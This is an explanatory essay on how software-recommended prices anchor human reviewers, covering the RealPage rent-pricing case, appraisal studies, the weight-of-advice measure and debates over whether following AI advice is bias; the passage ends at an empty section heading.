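# Anchoring of human price judgments on displayed software recommendations

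## How a displayed price can influence a reviewer, and how the influence is measured

Landlords, hotels, shops and mortgage lenders often use software to set or check prices. The software computes a price from past leases, bookings or sales and displays it to a person, who can accept or change it. In property valuation, such a program is usually called an automated valuation model, and it estimates what a home is worth from sales data and the home's features. The person is partly a safeguard, since someone who knows the building or the street may notice a wrong price before anyone pays it. But the person usually sees the software's price before choosing their own, and a number seen beforehand tends to pull later estimates towards it. Moving towards the software's price may be sensible if the software is good, but a strong pull may lead people to approve wrong prices that they would have caught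 working alone.

Suppose software recommends a rent of $2,100 a month for a flat. The building's manager would have priced it at $1,900 if she hadn't seen the recommendation. That $1,900 is an independent price, meaning a price a person forms without knowing the software's price for the same item. She sets the rent at $2,050. Whether anyone can work out how much the recommendation changed her price depends on when she saw it.

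### Two workflows

In a recommendation-first workflow, the manager opens the record for the flat and sees a recommended rent of $2,100. She considers the flat with that number in view, then either accepts it or overrides it by entering a different price. The system records the recommendation and the final rent, but not the $1,900 she would have chosen without seeing the recommendation, which she may never think of.

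The American company RealPage has two programs, AIRM and YieldStar, that recommend apartment rents. The US government's complaint against the company (Federal Register, 2025) alleges that the programs compute a new recommendation for each floor plan every night, and that in the morning the property manager accepts it, keeps the previous day's rent, or overrides it.

In a price-first workflow, the manager sees the flat's details but no price. She enters $1,900, and the system stores it before showing her the software's recommendation of $2,100. She can then keep her own price, accept the software's, or choose one in between. The system now has her initial price, the recommendation, and her final price. The order may also affect her judgment. In a related case, *First Impressions* (2026) found that AI summaries swayed people's ratings more when they came before user reviews than after them.

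Both workflows appear in the apartment-price experiments of Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*. They asked people recruited online to estimate what New York apartments had sold for, with help from a simple statistical model. In three of the four experiments, participants saw the model's price for each apartment and then gave their own. In the other, about 1,000 participants priced twelve apartments before learning that there was a model. They then returned to each apartment, saw a reminder of their first price followed by the model's price, and gave a final price.

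The researchers collected all twelve first prices together to fix a problem they had found in a pilot. The pilot had gone apartment by apartment: first price, model's price, final price, next apartment. Participants who could see the inner workings of a simple model ($350,000 per bathroom, $1,000 per square foot) gave first prices closer to the model's than other participants did, even though they had not yet seen its price for that apartment. The researchers suspect that these participants had learned the model's arithmetic from earlier apartments. Schultze, Stern and Schulz-Hardt (2025) found something similar in *Learning Processes in the Judge–Advisor System*, where advice on the distances between some European capitals improved people's unaided first estimates on later questions. Such learning is good for accuracy, but it also means that a manager who prices flats every day, and sees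 the software's price after each, may gradually come to give first prices close to the software's. The manager would still set each first price before seeing the software's price for that flat, but it would be less useful as a second opinion.

### Arbitrary numbers and informative ones

In the classic demonstration of anchoring, from 1974, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel numbered from 0 to 100 in front of participants, having rigged it to stop at 10 or 65. They asked each participant whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries was higher or lower than that number, and then what the percentage was. The median estimate was 25 among people who had seen 10, and 45 among people who had seen 65. A 55-point gap between the starting numbers therefore produced a 20-point gap between the median estimates, a little over a third as large.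 Paying participants for accuracy did not reduce the effect. Weber and Röseler (2025) describe anchoring as very robust.

Anchoring is well established, but its cause is less settled. Tversky and Kahneman thought that people start from the number and adjust away from it, but stop too soon. Chapman and Johnson (1999) proposed instead that the number brings to mind features of the item that fit it and makes other features harder to think of. *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model* later found no evidence for the one-directional adjustment that the older account requires. If Chapman and Johnson are right, a displayed price affects which features a reviewer considers as well as how far she adjusts. A manager who sees $2,100 on the screen stops before she gets down to $1,900. She also thinks of the new kitchen and the balcony, and is less likely to think of the bus stop under the bedroom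 window.

A price that software computes from leases on similar flats is evidence about the rent, so a manager would be wrong to ignore it. The number on the wheel had no bearing on the United Nations, and any effect it had on an answer was therefore an error. The behavioural economist Jason Collins explains this difference in Collins (2025), *Is following AI advice “anchoring bias”?* His example is a buyer who wants to bid on a four-bedroom house and starts from the sale price of the three-bedroom house next door. Collins would treat an AI recommendation as a prior, a starting belief that deserves more or less trust depending on how accurate the AI has been.

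Anchoring in the strict sense is the influence a displayed number has beyond what its information value justifies. If everything a manager knows about the software's record justifies raising her price from $1,900 to $2,000, but she raises it to $2,050, then $50 of the increase is anchoring and the other $100 is good use of evidence. In practice nobody knows the justified price, so people can look at the same behaviour and disagree about whether it is a bias.

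A displayed price can probably influence a reviewer as both advice and an anchor at the same time. In four experiments, Hütter and Fiedler (2019), in *Advice taking under uncertainty*, presented the same number either as advice or as an arbitrary anchor. People gave the arbitrary anchors less weight, so they could tell the difference to some extent, but the anchors still moved their final judgments. Whether the source was described as a human or a computer made no difference.

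### The weight of advice

Most measurements of this kind of influence come from a laboratory procedure called the judge-advisor system, which Sniezek and Buckley introduced in 1995. The "judge" is the person who has to decide, and the "advisor" is whoever or whatever supplies a recommendation. The judge makes a first estimate, receives the advice, and then makes a final estimate. A price-first workflow is the same procedure with the manager as judge and the software as advisor. The standard measure is the share of the gap between first estimate and advice that the final estimate closes:

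weight of advice = |final − first| / |advice − first|

For the flat, this is |2,050 − 1,900| / |2,100 − 1,900| = 150/200 = 0.75. A manager who stuck to $1,900 would score 0, and one who adopted $2,100 would score 1. The final rent of $2,050 is a weighted average, with three quarters of the weight on the software's price and one quarter on the manager's.

The weight of advice is undefined when the first estimate equals the advice, because the denominator is then zero. This would have happened if the manager's own price had been $2,100. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues left such cases out of their averages, but the advice may still have had an effect in them. Schultze, Rakotoarisoa and Schulz-Hardt (2015), in *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization*, treat a change in confidence as a second way of using advice. A manager who sees her own figure on the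 screen may well become more confident in it, and the weight of advice does not measure that change.

The ratio can also mislead when the gap between the first price and the recommendation is very small. If the manager's first price is $2,090 and she ends at $2,110, the ratio is 2, even though she changed her price by only $20. And because the formula takes absolute values, it ignores direction, so a manager who reacts against the software and cuts her price from $1,900 to $1,750 also scores 0.75. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, a study of pathologists working with AI, give a version without the absolute values, which would give that manager −0.75. They also note that researchers often replace values below 0 with 0 and values above 1 with 1, which can hide the true size of the effect.

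These choices change the published numbers. In a forecasting experiment, *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) reports an average weight of advice of 0.41 for a personal AI and 0.44 for a human expert, after excluding small gaps and limiting the ratios to between 0 and 1. A second method, which fits a single weight to the pooled forecasts, gave 0.55 for both.

An average can also fail to match any individual reviewer. *Decline, Adopt, or Compromise* (Himmelstein and Budescu, 2022) models advice-taking as a choice among those three responses, with a compromise weight only for the people who compromise. An average of 0.75 across four managers could mean that all four moved three quarters of the way to $2,100, or that three accepted the recommendation outright and the fourth ignored it. The difference matters to anyone worried that managers approve recommendations without reading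 them.

A high weight on the displayed number also does not prove anchoring in the strict sense. Rosbach and colleagues had 28 pathology experts estimate the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images, once alone and again at least two weeks later with an AI's estimate in view. The AI's estimates influenced the final answers nearly as much as the experts' own earlier estimates did, which the researchers take as confirming anchoring bias. But the experts also became more accurate overall with the AI's help, so at least some of the adjustment was justified, and the weight alone cannot show how much.

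In a recommendation-first workflow, the weight of advice cannot be computed because the manager does not set a price before seeing the recommendation. The record holds only the recommendation of $2,100 and her final price of $2,050. If she would have said $1,900 alone, her weight of advice was 0.75; if $2,000, it was 0.5; and if $2,050, the software did not move her. Asking her afterwards what she would have charged does not help much, since she answers with the $2,100 already in mind. Researchers can still compare groups by showing the recommendation to some people and withholding it from others, or by showing different people different numbers, as Tversky and Kahneman did. These comparisons measure the average effect on a group, but not the effect on this manager's price for this flat.

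### What an acceptance rate leaves out

Companies rarely know what price a reviewer would have chosen before seeing the recommendation, but they do know how often reviewers accept it. A high acceptance rate alone does not show strong influence. RealPage counts a recommendation as accepted when the final price is within 1% of it. By this measure, according to the complaint in the Federal Register, landlords across the United States accepted 40–50% of recommendations for new leases between January 2017 and June 2023. Nearly 60% of final prices were within 2.5% of the recommendation, and more than 85% were within 5%. The government presents these figures as evidence that the recommendations heavily influence landlords.

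They may well do so, but these figures are weak evidence for it. A 1% band around $2,100 extends only $21 either way, so the manager who went from $1,900 to $2,050 counts as having rejected the recommendation, although she moved three quarters of the way towards it. A colleague who arrived at $2,095 unaided counts as having accepted it. Widening the band to 5% would count the first manager as accepting, but also everyone who would have chosen a price between $1,995 and $2,205 without the software. Much of the apparent compliance could therefore come from managers who would have chosen similar prices anyway.

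A reviewer may also accept a displayed price because refusing it takes more effort. The complaint alleges that a manager could accept many RealPage recommendations at once but had to refuse them one by one. It also alleges that each refusal needed "specific business commentary" and went to a RealPage pricing advisor, who could take a disagreement to the manager's superior. To avoid this process, a manager may approve $2,100 for a flat she still thinks is worth $1,900.

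Default settings can lead to a recommended price being accepted without anyone judging it. RealPage's programs have an auto-accept function, which the Department of Justice's proposed final judgment defines as a feature that automatically implements a recommended price within set limits. According to the complaint, the default limits were a change of 3% in a day and 8% in a week. If the flat's rent was $2,050 yesterday, a recommendation of $2,100 is a rise of 2.4% and could take effect before the manager has looked at it. Under the settlement, as summarized in the law firm Reed Smith's *Algorithmic pricing under pressure*, auto-accept must now work within limits that the user sets, and RealPage may not require anyone to accept its prices.

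Override rates have the same weakness. Collins points out that in experiments that count how often people disagree with an AI, a low count is equally consistent with two explanations: people may start at the AI's answer and adjust too little, or they may have decided to defer unless they see a clear reason not to.

### What a check would have to do

A human review is a check if it changes wrong recommendations more often than right ones, before they take effect. Suppose that 20 of 100 recommended rents are wrong. One manager overrides 10 of the 20 wrong ones (50%) and 8 of the 80 right ones (10%). Another manager also overrides 18 recommendations, but more or less at random, changing about 4 wrong ones and 14 right ones. Only the first manager's review is a check, although both managers accept 82% of the recommendations.

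Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked whether people follow a model when it is correct and deviate when it makes a mistake. For most of the apartments in their study, they could score people's answers against actual sale prices. Judgments about rents are harder to score because the evidence that a rent of $2,100 was wrong comes later. The flat may stand empty for two months if the rent was too high, or be let within an hour if it was too low.

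Rosbach and colleagues found that in about 7% of AI-assisted estimates, an expert who had been right alone gave a wrong answer after seeing a wrong one from the AI. An estimate counted as right if it fell on the correct side of a 25% threshold that matters for genetic testing. They could identify these cases only because they had the experts' earlier, unaided estimates. In a workflow that showed the AI's answer first, each case would have looked like an ordinary acceptance.

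There are three competing views of how displayed prices affect this kind of review. The first is that seeing the software's price first weakens the check, because the reviewer then judges the item with that number in mind and misses errors that an independent price would have exposed. The second is that following the software is mostly sound judgment, since its price often reflects more information than the reviewer's own, and the right weight to give it depends on which of the two is more accurate. The third is that price setters hold too firmly to their own prices, as research on advice would suggest. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2023) cites a typical movement towards advice of only about 30%.

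## The view that seeing the software's price first weakens the human check

On the first view, a displayed price changes how the reviewer looks for evidence. A manager who sees $2,100 before she has thought about the flat starts by asking whether $2,100 is reasonable, rather than what the flat is worth. She finds two similar flats that let for about that much and stops looking. If the software has overpriced the flat because its data leave out the bus stop under the bedroom window, her review will probably repeat the mistake, and the price will look as though someone has checked it.

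Much of the evidence for this comes from property valuation, where researchers studied the influence of displayed numbers well before software supplied them.

### List prices and estate agents

In 1987 Gregory Northcraft and Margaret Neale sent dozens of estate agents to look round one of two houses for sale in Tucson, Arizona. The psychologist Scott Plous describes the study in a textbook chapter, *Anchoring and Adjustment*. Each agent had twenty minutes at the house and a ten-page packet of the information that agents normally use, including recent sales nearby. The packets for each house differed only in its list price, which the researchers set 11–12% below the official appraisal, 4% below it, 4% above it, or 11–12% above it. For the house appraised at $135,000, the agents' average answers were:

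| Question | List price $119,900 | List price $129,900 | List price $139,900 | List price $149,900 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated appraisal value | $114,204 | $126,772 | $125,041 | $128,754 |
| Recommended selling price | $117,745 | $127,836 | $128,530 | $130,981 |
| Reasonable price to pay | $111,454 | $123,209 | $124,653 | $127,318 |
| Lowest offer to accept | $111,136 | $122,254 | $121,884 | $123,818 |

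A $30,000 difference in list price produced a $14,550 difference in the estimated appraisal value, just under half as large. That is a bigger share than Tversky and Kahneman got from their wheel, even though these agents were professionals who had just walked through the house. Only one agent in ten named the list price among their top three considerations. Some may have been reluctant to admit using it, but Plous thinks many were unaware of its influence. If he is right, a reviewer's account of how she reached a price is a poor guide to whether the software influenced her.

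Most of the change in the agents' estimates came between the two lowest list prices, and raising the list price from $129,900 to $149,900 added only about $2,000. Every group valued the house below its official appraisal, so the agents who saw the highest list price came closest to it. The study shows that a list price moves professional estimates, but not that it always makes them worse. A list price also normally carries some information, since a seller has chosen it.

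Kazak, Zarębska and colleagues (2026), in *The Anchoring Effect in Real Estate Decisions*, ran a similar test on 170 Polish valuers, brokers, property managers and academics. Five experts first priced an apartment from a short description, at an average of 217,000 zloty. The 170 participants then read the same description with a "proposed" price of either 139,000 or 295,000 zloty added at the end. Their estimates averaged 195,882 zloty with the lower price and 267,508 zloty with the higher one. The difference between these averages was 46% of the difference between the proposed prices. Researchers call this percentage the anchoring index, and *Real estate list price anchoring and cognitive ability* reports an index of 67% for estate agents.

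Kazak and colleagues found no relationship between experience and accuracy, and concluded that expertise doesn't guarantee an unbiased valuation. But they measured accuracy as a signed error, with overestimates positive and underestimates negative, and pooled the groups shown the high and low prices. If experienced people had resisted both prices better, their smaller overestimates and underestimates would still have largely cancelled out. The description also deliberately left out the apartment's location, so nobody could use local knowledge.

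### Expert appraisers in familiar and unfamiliar areas

Local knowledge may matter a good deal. Diaz (1997), in *An Investigation into the Impact of Previous Expert Value Estimates*, asked apprentice and expert appraisers to value a vacant piece of industrial land, and gave some of them an anonymous expert's earlier estimate. He expected strong evidence that they would follow the estimate. Those who saw it did lean towards it, but the difference was not statistically significant.

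Diaz and Hansz (1997), in *How valuers use the value opinions of others*, then tested appraisers valuing a property in an unfamiliar area. This time the anonymous expert's value influenced them, compared with a control group that had seen no earlier value.

The two experiments suggest that general training in valuation gives little protection against the influence of a displayed number, and that knowing the local market may give more. An appraiser who knows what land sells for on that road can compare the other expert's price with her own estimate. If the same holds for pricing software, the manager who works in the building would be a better check than someone at head office who approves rents for forty towns.

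One significant result and one non-significant result don't establish that the two groups differ, especially when both results leaned the same way. A difference could also be reasonable, because an appraiser who knows little about an area has good reason to follow someone who may know more. Klamer, Bakker and Gruis (2017), in *Research bias in judgement bias studies*, reviewed 32 studies of valuers and found evidence of anchoring in unfamiliar areas, but only limited and mixed evidence in familiar ones. They add that clients choose valuers partly for their local expertise, so experiments in unfamiliar areas may be less representative of ordinary practice.

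Appraisers also don't follow every number they see. *The use of reference points in valuation judgment* (Diaz and Hansz, 2001) reports that, in unfamiliar areas, the agreed but uncompleted sale price of a comparable property influenced appraisers most, followed by that of the property being valued, and then other experts' opinions. This order fits how acceptable each source is in American appraisal training. *Understanding the Behavioural Paradigm in Property Research*, a review by the same two researchers, describes another experiment in which expert appraisers disregarded a property's tax assessment, which is not an approved source in their training. If approval matters this much, a price from software that an employer has bought and told staff to use may well influence them strongly, though none of these experiments tested such a price.

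### Searching for support

In a 1996 survey by Paul Gallimore, discussed in the review by Diaz and Hansz, expert valuers said they make an early judgment of a property's value and then look for evidence to support it. In other studies, knowing a property's sale price affected both which comparable sales valuers chose and the value they reached.

American mortgage appraisals leave plenty of room for anchoring. The appraiser picks at least three recent sales nearby, adjusts each price for differences such as floor area, and then weights the adjusted prices to reach a single value. If the adjusted prices are $290,000, $300,000 and $315,000, the appraiser can justify any value in that range by choosing the weights. Krivorotov and Lacour-Little (2017), in *AVM versus Appraisal-Based Underwriting in Refinance Mortgages*, cite research by Eriksen and colleagues on house purchases from 2013 to 2017,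 which found that over 90% of appraisals were at or above the agreed sale price and that appraisers weighted the comparable sales unevenly to reach those values.

A mortgage refinancing has no agreed sale price. The owner and the loan officer put an initial estimate of the home's value on the loan application, but the rules forbid anyone to share it with the appraiser. Krivorotov and Lacour-Little compared the estimate with the appraisal for about 2 million refinancings in which the owner took out little or no extra cash. About 7.5% of the appraisals exactly matched the estimate, and a simulation ruled out coincidence and rounding as the explanation. The share stayed about the same when the researchers left out homes with a recent sale, which might have guided both figures. Some appraisers had presumably learned the estimate and adopted it.

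Exact matches were more common when the initial estimate was above the value from an automated valuation model. A good check would produce fewer exact matches in those cases, because those estimates are the most likely to be too high. This is probably the best field evidence here that a review can repeat the errors it should catch.

The 7.5% match rate doesn't measure how strongly the estimate pulled appraisers, because nobody knows how many of them saw it, and one who moved most of the way towards it doesn't count as a match. The estimate also came from people who wanted the loan to go through, so an appraiser who matched it may have been trying to please them. The matches were concentrated among certain appraisers. The damage seems to have been small. Loans with an exact match were not noticeably more likely to default, although loans valued by the appraisers who often matched were slightly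 more likely to.

Tidwell (2011), in *An Investigation into Appraisal Bias*, suggests why appraisers might keep relying on earlier values. Nobody can observe a property's true market value directly, so appraisers rarely find out that they were wrong. They may then treat agreement with a previous valuation as a sign that they did the job well.

### When disagreeing has a cost

A reviewer can also approve a price she doesn't believe in. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) presents a model in which a recommendation changes how much a person stands to lose by deviating from it, as well as what the person believes. Software recommends either a safe action or a risky one, and the person then chooses between them. The paper's examples are judges and doctors, but the model also fits a simple rent decision.

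Let the safe action be a rent of $1,900 and the risky one a rent of $2,100, which will leave the flat empty if demand is weak. Let *a* be the cost of charging $1,900 when a tenant would have paid $2,100, and *b* the cost of charging $2,100 when nobody will pay it. A manager who cares only about these costs charges $2,100 as long as she thinks the probability of weak demand is no higher than

a / (a + b)

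If each mistake costs $1,000, this threshold is 50%.

McLaughlin and Spiess then add a personal cost, *d*, which the manager bears if she goes against the recommendation and turns out to be wrong. It could be an audit, trouble with her boss, or the extra sting of a loss she could have avoided by doing as the software recommended. (They allow a different cost in each direction, but one is enough here.) The threshold now depends on the recommendation:

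- if the software recommends $2,100: (a + d) / (a + b + d)
- if the software recommends $1,900: a / (a + b + d)

With *d* also at $1,000, the thresholds are 67% and 33%. Suppose the manager considers everything she knows, including the software's recommendation, and puts the probability of weak demand at 60%. She should charge $1,900. But if the software has recommended $2,100, she charges $2,100, because 60% is below the new threshold of 67%. Whenever her estimate is between 33% and 67%, she follows the software's recommendation.

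The manager in this model hasn't misjudged anything, so warning her about anchoring wouldn't help. Less of what she knows about the flat affects the rent, and McLaughlin and Spiess show that this makes decisions worse. The written justification that RealPage allegedly required for each refusal is a similar deterrent, except that a manager has to provide it whether or not she turns out to be right. The model is also simpler than real pricing, where a manager who fears blame could compromise on $2,050.

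### When a review does worse than the software alone

A reviewer who accepts every recommendation does no worse than the software. *When Are Two Lists Better than One?* (Donahue, Gollapudi and Kollias, 2023) proves, under particular assumptions, that an anchored reviewer who occasionally changes a recommendation can do worse. In the paper's model, software ranks a set of items and shows its top few to a person, who must pick one of them. The pair succeeds only if the person picks the best item in the set.

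The person and the software each rank the items with errors that follow the Mallows model, a standard model of noisy rankings. In this model, a ranking is less likely the more pairs of items it puts in the wrong order. If the two rankings are independent, the person and the software can do better together than either would alone. Donahue and colleagues prove this for partners of equal accuracy when the software shows two items.

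They represent anchoring with a weight between 0 and 1. At 0, the person's rankings scatter around the true order. At 1, they scatter around the software's order, and the person and the software together always do worse than the software alone.

Suppose, for example, that the software's first choice is best 60% of the time and its second choice 25% of the time. A fully anchored reviewer has no evidence of her own, but she switches to the second choice at random in 20% of cases. Together, she and the software then pick the best option in 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 25% = 53% of cases, down from 60% for the software alone. A reviewer with independent knowledge would switch mainly when the first choice was wrong. If she switched in 10% of the cases where the first choice was best and 70% of those where the second was, they would pick the best option 71.5% of the time.

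The theorem doesn't fit a single displayed price very well. In the model, a person shown only one item has no choice, but a property manager can usually enter any rent. The model also counts every near miss as a failure, although a rent of $2,095 is almost as good as the ideal $2,100. Full anchoring is also an extreme case. The closest match in pricing would be a screen that offers two or three rents in order of preference.

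The basic reason does apply to a single price. Suppose the software's rents have a typical (root-mean-square) error of $100, and an anchored reviewer makes changes of typically $50 that are unrelated to the right figure. Her changes raise the typical error to √(100² + 50²), or about $112. If she had instead formed an independent price as accurate as the software's, with unrelated errors, averaging the two would have cut the typical error to about $71.

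### Recording the human price first

Researchers have proposed several ways to reduce anchoring. Plous suggests imagining an equally extreme number in the opposite direction, so a manager who sees a surprisingly high rent would ask what she would think of a surprisingly low one. McLaughlin and Spiess propose that software withhold some recommendations, particularly uncertain ones. Tidwell favors better market data, reasoning that appraisers rely on earlier values partly because evidence is expensive to find.

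If seeing the software's price first weakens the manager's check, the most direct remedy is for her to set her own price before she sees it, as participants did in one of the New York apartment experiments. She would then choose her comparable flats without the software's $2,100 in mind, and the company could look into the flats where the two prices differed most. This workflow is close to the independent case in Donahue and colleagues' model, where the person and the software form their rankings separately.

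How much it helps a reviewer to record her own price before seeing the software's depends on what was going wrong. If the displayed price was distorting her search for evidence, she can now search before seeing it. She may still give way once it appears, and only experiments that vary the order can measure how much. If she was afraid of being blamed, recording a price first may change little, because she still takes a risk by sticking to her $1,900. A reviewer who doesn't know the area will record an independent price that isn't very accurate.

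The remedy also fails if the reviewer learns the software's price before entering her own. Some refinancing appraisers seem to have learned the initial estimate before giving their own.

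## The view that following the software is mostly sound judgment

On the second view, the manager who moves from $1,900 to $2,050 is probably right to do so. The software has compared far more leases than she has, and changing your mind in response to evidence isn't a bias. We can use a little algebra to calculate how far she should move.

### The best weight on the software's price

Suppose that the manager's prices and the software's prices both scatter around the right rent, with no tendency to be too high or too low. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so that her mistake on a flat tells you nothing about the software's. (If the two tend to make the same mistakes, the best weight is different.) Let *h* be the manager's typical error and *s* the software's, both as root-mean-square errors. If she puts a weight *w* on the software's price and 1 − *w* on her own, the average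 squared error of her final price is

(1 − w)²h² + w²s²

As *w* rises, her own errors matter less and the software's matter more. The total is smallest when (1 − w)h² = ws², which gives

w = h² / (h² + s²)

The best weight on the software is therefore the human error variance divided by the sum of the human and software error variances. Bednarik and Schultze (2015), in *The effectiveness of imperfect weighting in advice taking*, reach the same formula by assuming normally distributed errors and finding the true value that makes the two estimates most likely.

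If the manager's typical error is $200 and the software's is $100, the best weight is 40,000 / 50,000 = 0.8. A manager who closes four fifths of the gap is behaving correctly, and for our flat she would end at $2,060. The manager who stopped at $2,050 moved $10 too little. Other weights would give these typical errors:

| Weight on the software | Typical error of the final price |
|---|---|
| 0 (her own price) | $200 |
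| 0.3 | $143 |
| 0.5 | $112 |
| 0.75 | $90 |
| 0.8 | $89 |
| 1 (the software's price) | $100 |

A price halfway between the manager's own and the software's is worse here than the software's price. The best possible manager would set prices nearly always close to the software's, and an auditor might well suspect her of not doing her job.

The manager is unlikely to know either error exactly. Bednarik and Schultze also work out what happens when people misjudge the ratio between the two variances. If she misjudges it by a factor of three in her own favor, she gives the software a weight of only 0.57, and her typical error rises from $89 to $103. If she misjudges it by the same factor in the software's favor, she gives it a weight of 0.92, and her typical error is $94. So when the software is more accurate, trusting it a bit too much adds less error than trusting it too little.

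### An experiment that blamed anchoring

The leading attempt to show that reliance on AI advice is anchoring comes from Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Deciding Fast and Slow*. They asked people to predict whether a student would pass or fail a class, using facts about the student and an AI's prediction. Their model of how people combine the two is a modified version of Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating beliefs:

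odds of a pass = (evidence from the student's record)^α × (evidence from the AI)^β × (prior odds)^γ

Each ratio measures how much more likely a piece of evidence is if the student will pass than if the student will fail. When all three exponents are 1, this is ordinary Bayesian updating. Anchoring is a β above 1, which gives the AI's prediction more weight than it should have.

Suppose the prior odds are even, the student's record makes a fail twice as likely as a pass, and the AI predicts a pass. If the AI is right 85% of the time, both for students who pass and for students who fail, its prediction favors a pass by 85 to 15, or 5.7 to 1. The combined odds are 2.8 to 1 in favor of a pass, so a rational person follows the AI. A β of 2 would square the prediction's odds to 32 to 1, and the person would follow the AI even if the record made a fail twenty times as likely as a pass.

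Rastogi and colleagues couldn't observe β directly, so they measured how often people agreed with the AI, which a higher β makes more likely.

Their first experiment had 47 participants, recruited online. In 15 training cases, participants made a prediction and then saw the right answer and the AI's. The researchers told them that the AI was 85% accurate and chose training cases that matched this figure, although its accuracy on the full set of test data was 66.5%. In 8 of the 36 test cases, the researchers also reversed a correct AI prediction, which lowered the accuracy of the displayed predictions to 58.3%. Participants had 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds for each case. They disagreed with the reversed predictions 48% of the time when they had 10 seconds and 67% of the time when they had 25. On the other cases, they disagreed about 10% of the time, however long they had. The researchers concluded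 that extra time reduces anchoring.

In the second experiment, with 479 participants, the AI had no access to three useful facts that participants could see, such as how many hours the student studied each week. It was right in about 60% of the 40 test cases, but the researchers again described it as 85% accurate. One group worked without the AI, and four groups saw its predictions under different time limits. The table compares overall accuracy with accuracy on the cases where the AI was wrong and had low confidence in its own prediction:

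| Group | All cases | AI wrong, with low confidence |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 61.9% | 61.8% |
| AI, 18 seconds per case | 61.5% | 36.4% |
| AI, 10 or 25 seconds at random | 61.1% | 36.2% |
| AI, 25 seconds if its confidence was low, otherwise 10 | 61.0% | 37.5% |
| The same, with the AI's confidence shown as "low" or "high" | 61.9% | 43.8% |

Rastogi and colleagues attribute the drop in the right-hand column to anchoring bias. Showing people the AI's confidence seems to have helped them resist some of its mistakes, although the design can't separate the effect of that label from that of the extra time.

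### Does Collins's objection succeed?

Collins objects that the participants had good reason to follow the AI. The researchers had told them it was 85% accurate, and their training confirmed this. To do as well as the unaided group on the cases where the AI was wrong, they would have had to ignore it on those cases. Collins also points out that people gained from the AI when it was right. They must have, because overall accuracy barely changed while accuracy fell sharply on the cases the AI got wrong.

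The researchers' own model supports the first objection. Predictions that are right 58.3% of the time justify odds of only 1.4 to 1. A participant who believed the 85% figure and gave the AI's prediction odds of 5.7 to 1 would appear to have a β of about 5, even though she had only trusted the experimenters.

The reversed predictions allow a rough check. Before the reversal, the AI had given its answer a probability of between 60% and 80%, so the student's record favored that answer by at most 4 to 1. Someone who read the record the same way and believed the AI was 85% accurate should have followed every reversed prediction, because 85% accuracy implies odds of about 5.7 to 1, which outweigh 4 to 1. Participants rejected about half to two thirds of these predictions, so by this standard they relied on the AI too little. They may have doubted the 85% figure or found the record more one-sided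 than the AI's probabilities implied, but the result gives little sign of blind reliance.

Nor does the effect of extra time settle the matter. Someone with 25 seconds can read more of the student's record, and having better information of your own is a good reason to rely less on advice. In the rent example, a manager who halved her typical error to $100 by inspecting the flat should cut the software's weight from 0.8 to 0.5. (Collins also notes that the time effect was barely significant and that the researchers hadn't registered their analysis in advance.)

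Collins is right that these experiments don't demonstrate a bias, since reasonable trust in the software and an irrational pull toward its recommendations would both have produced high agreement. For the same reason, the experiments don't support Collins's further claim that anchoring is the wrong label.

Many other studies share this problem. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, argue that researchers can call a decision biased only if participants had enough information to work out the best one. They examined 39 studies that drew conclusions about flaws in people's AI-assisted decisions, and only 10 met this standard in at least one condition. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' apartment study met it in some conditions but not others. Rastogi and colleagues' study wasn't in the sample, but Hullman and colleagues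 describe the same flaw in other studies, where participants were told one accuracy figure and then worked with a model that had a different one.

Collins suspects that with an AI that really was 85% accurate, the problem would have been too little reliance. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, ran an experiment closer to that case. They had 1,501 people judge whether statements were true or false after showing them an AI's probability that each was true. The probabilities were calibrated, so about 80% of the statements rated 80% likely to be true were true, and the researchers explained this to participants. When the AI gave either answer a probability above about 70%, participants would have done better to simply follow it. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this mainly to participants' overconfidence in their own information, rather than to distrust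 of the AI. Fact-checking is a different task from pricing flats, but this is decent evidence that people don't over-rely on AI advice as a general rule.

### What would show a bias

A property manager seldom has a reliable accuracy figure for her software. Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) point out in *Learning from an Unknown DGP* that without one, there is no single right amount to move her price toward the recommendation, because the Bayesian answer depends on what she assumes about the software. Some behavior would still be hard to defend on any reasonable assumption.

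It would be a bias, for instance, to move towards a number that you know to be worthless. In four experiments, Schultze, Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt (2017), in *On the inability to ignore useless advice*, found that people adjusted their estimates towards advice they had been told was useless. The effect remained after the analysis allowed for any deliberate use of the advice. The pull that the researchers attribute to anchoring was also no weaker for bad advice than for good. This is much better evidence of anchoring than high agreement with an AI, and it counts against the idea that people's use of advice is wholly rational. But the pull doesn't necessarily make prices worse. A manager who would deliberately give good software a weight of 0.5, when 0.8 is best, will set better rents if an unconscious pull raises that weight to 0.7.

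Giving the same weight to good and bad software would also be a sign of bias. In an experiment by Love, Gronau and colleagues (2024), *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy*, 89 people estimated the proportions of two colors in a display, saw a machine's recommendation, and then revised their estimates. The recommendations began within 1.5 percentage points of the truth, got worse for a while (up to 10 points off), and then recovered. The average weight people gave them went from 0.57 to 0.32 and back to 0.46, so people responded to quality, but not enough. Going by the average errors reported in the paper, the best weights were roughly 0.95 for the accurate recommendations and between 0.25 and 0.3 for the poor ones, so people gave good advice far too little weight and bad advice slightly too much. They also learned the true answer after every estimate, which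 property managers don't.

A sound reviewer with the same knowledge of the flat should also reach the same final price whether she sees the $2,100 recommendation before or after forming her own view. *Deciding Fast and Slow* can't test this, because everyone who saw the AI's prediction saw it before answering. Other researchers have varied the order, and *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) reanalyzes one such experiment. A difference between the two orders would show that something besides information is affecting the price, but not which order gives the better price, or whether the cause is anchoring or that people think harder when they have to answer first.

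### The rare large error

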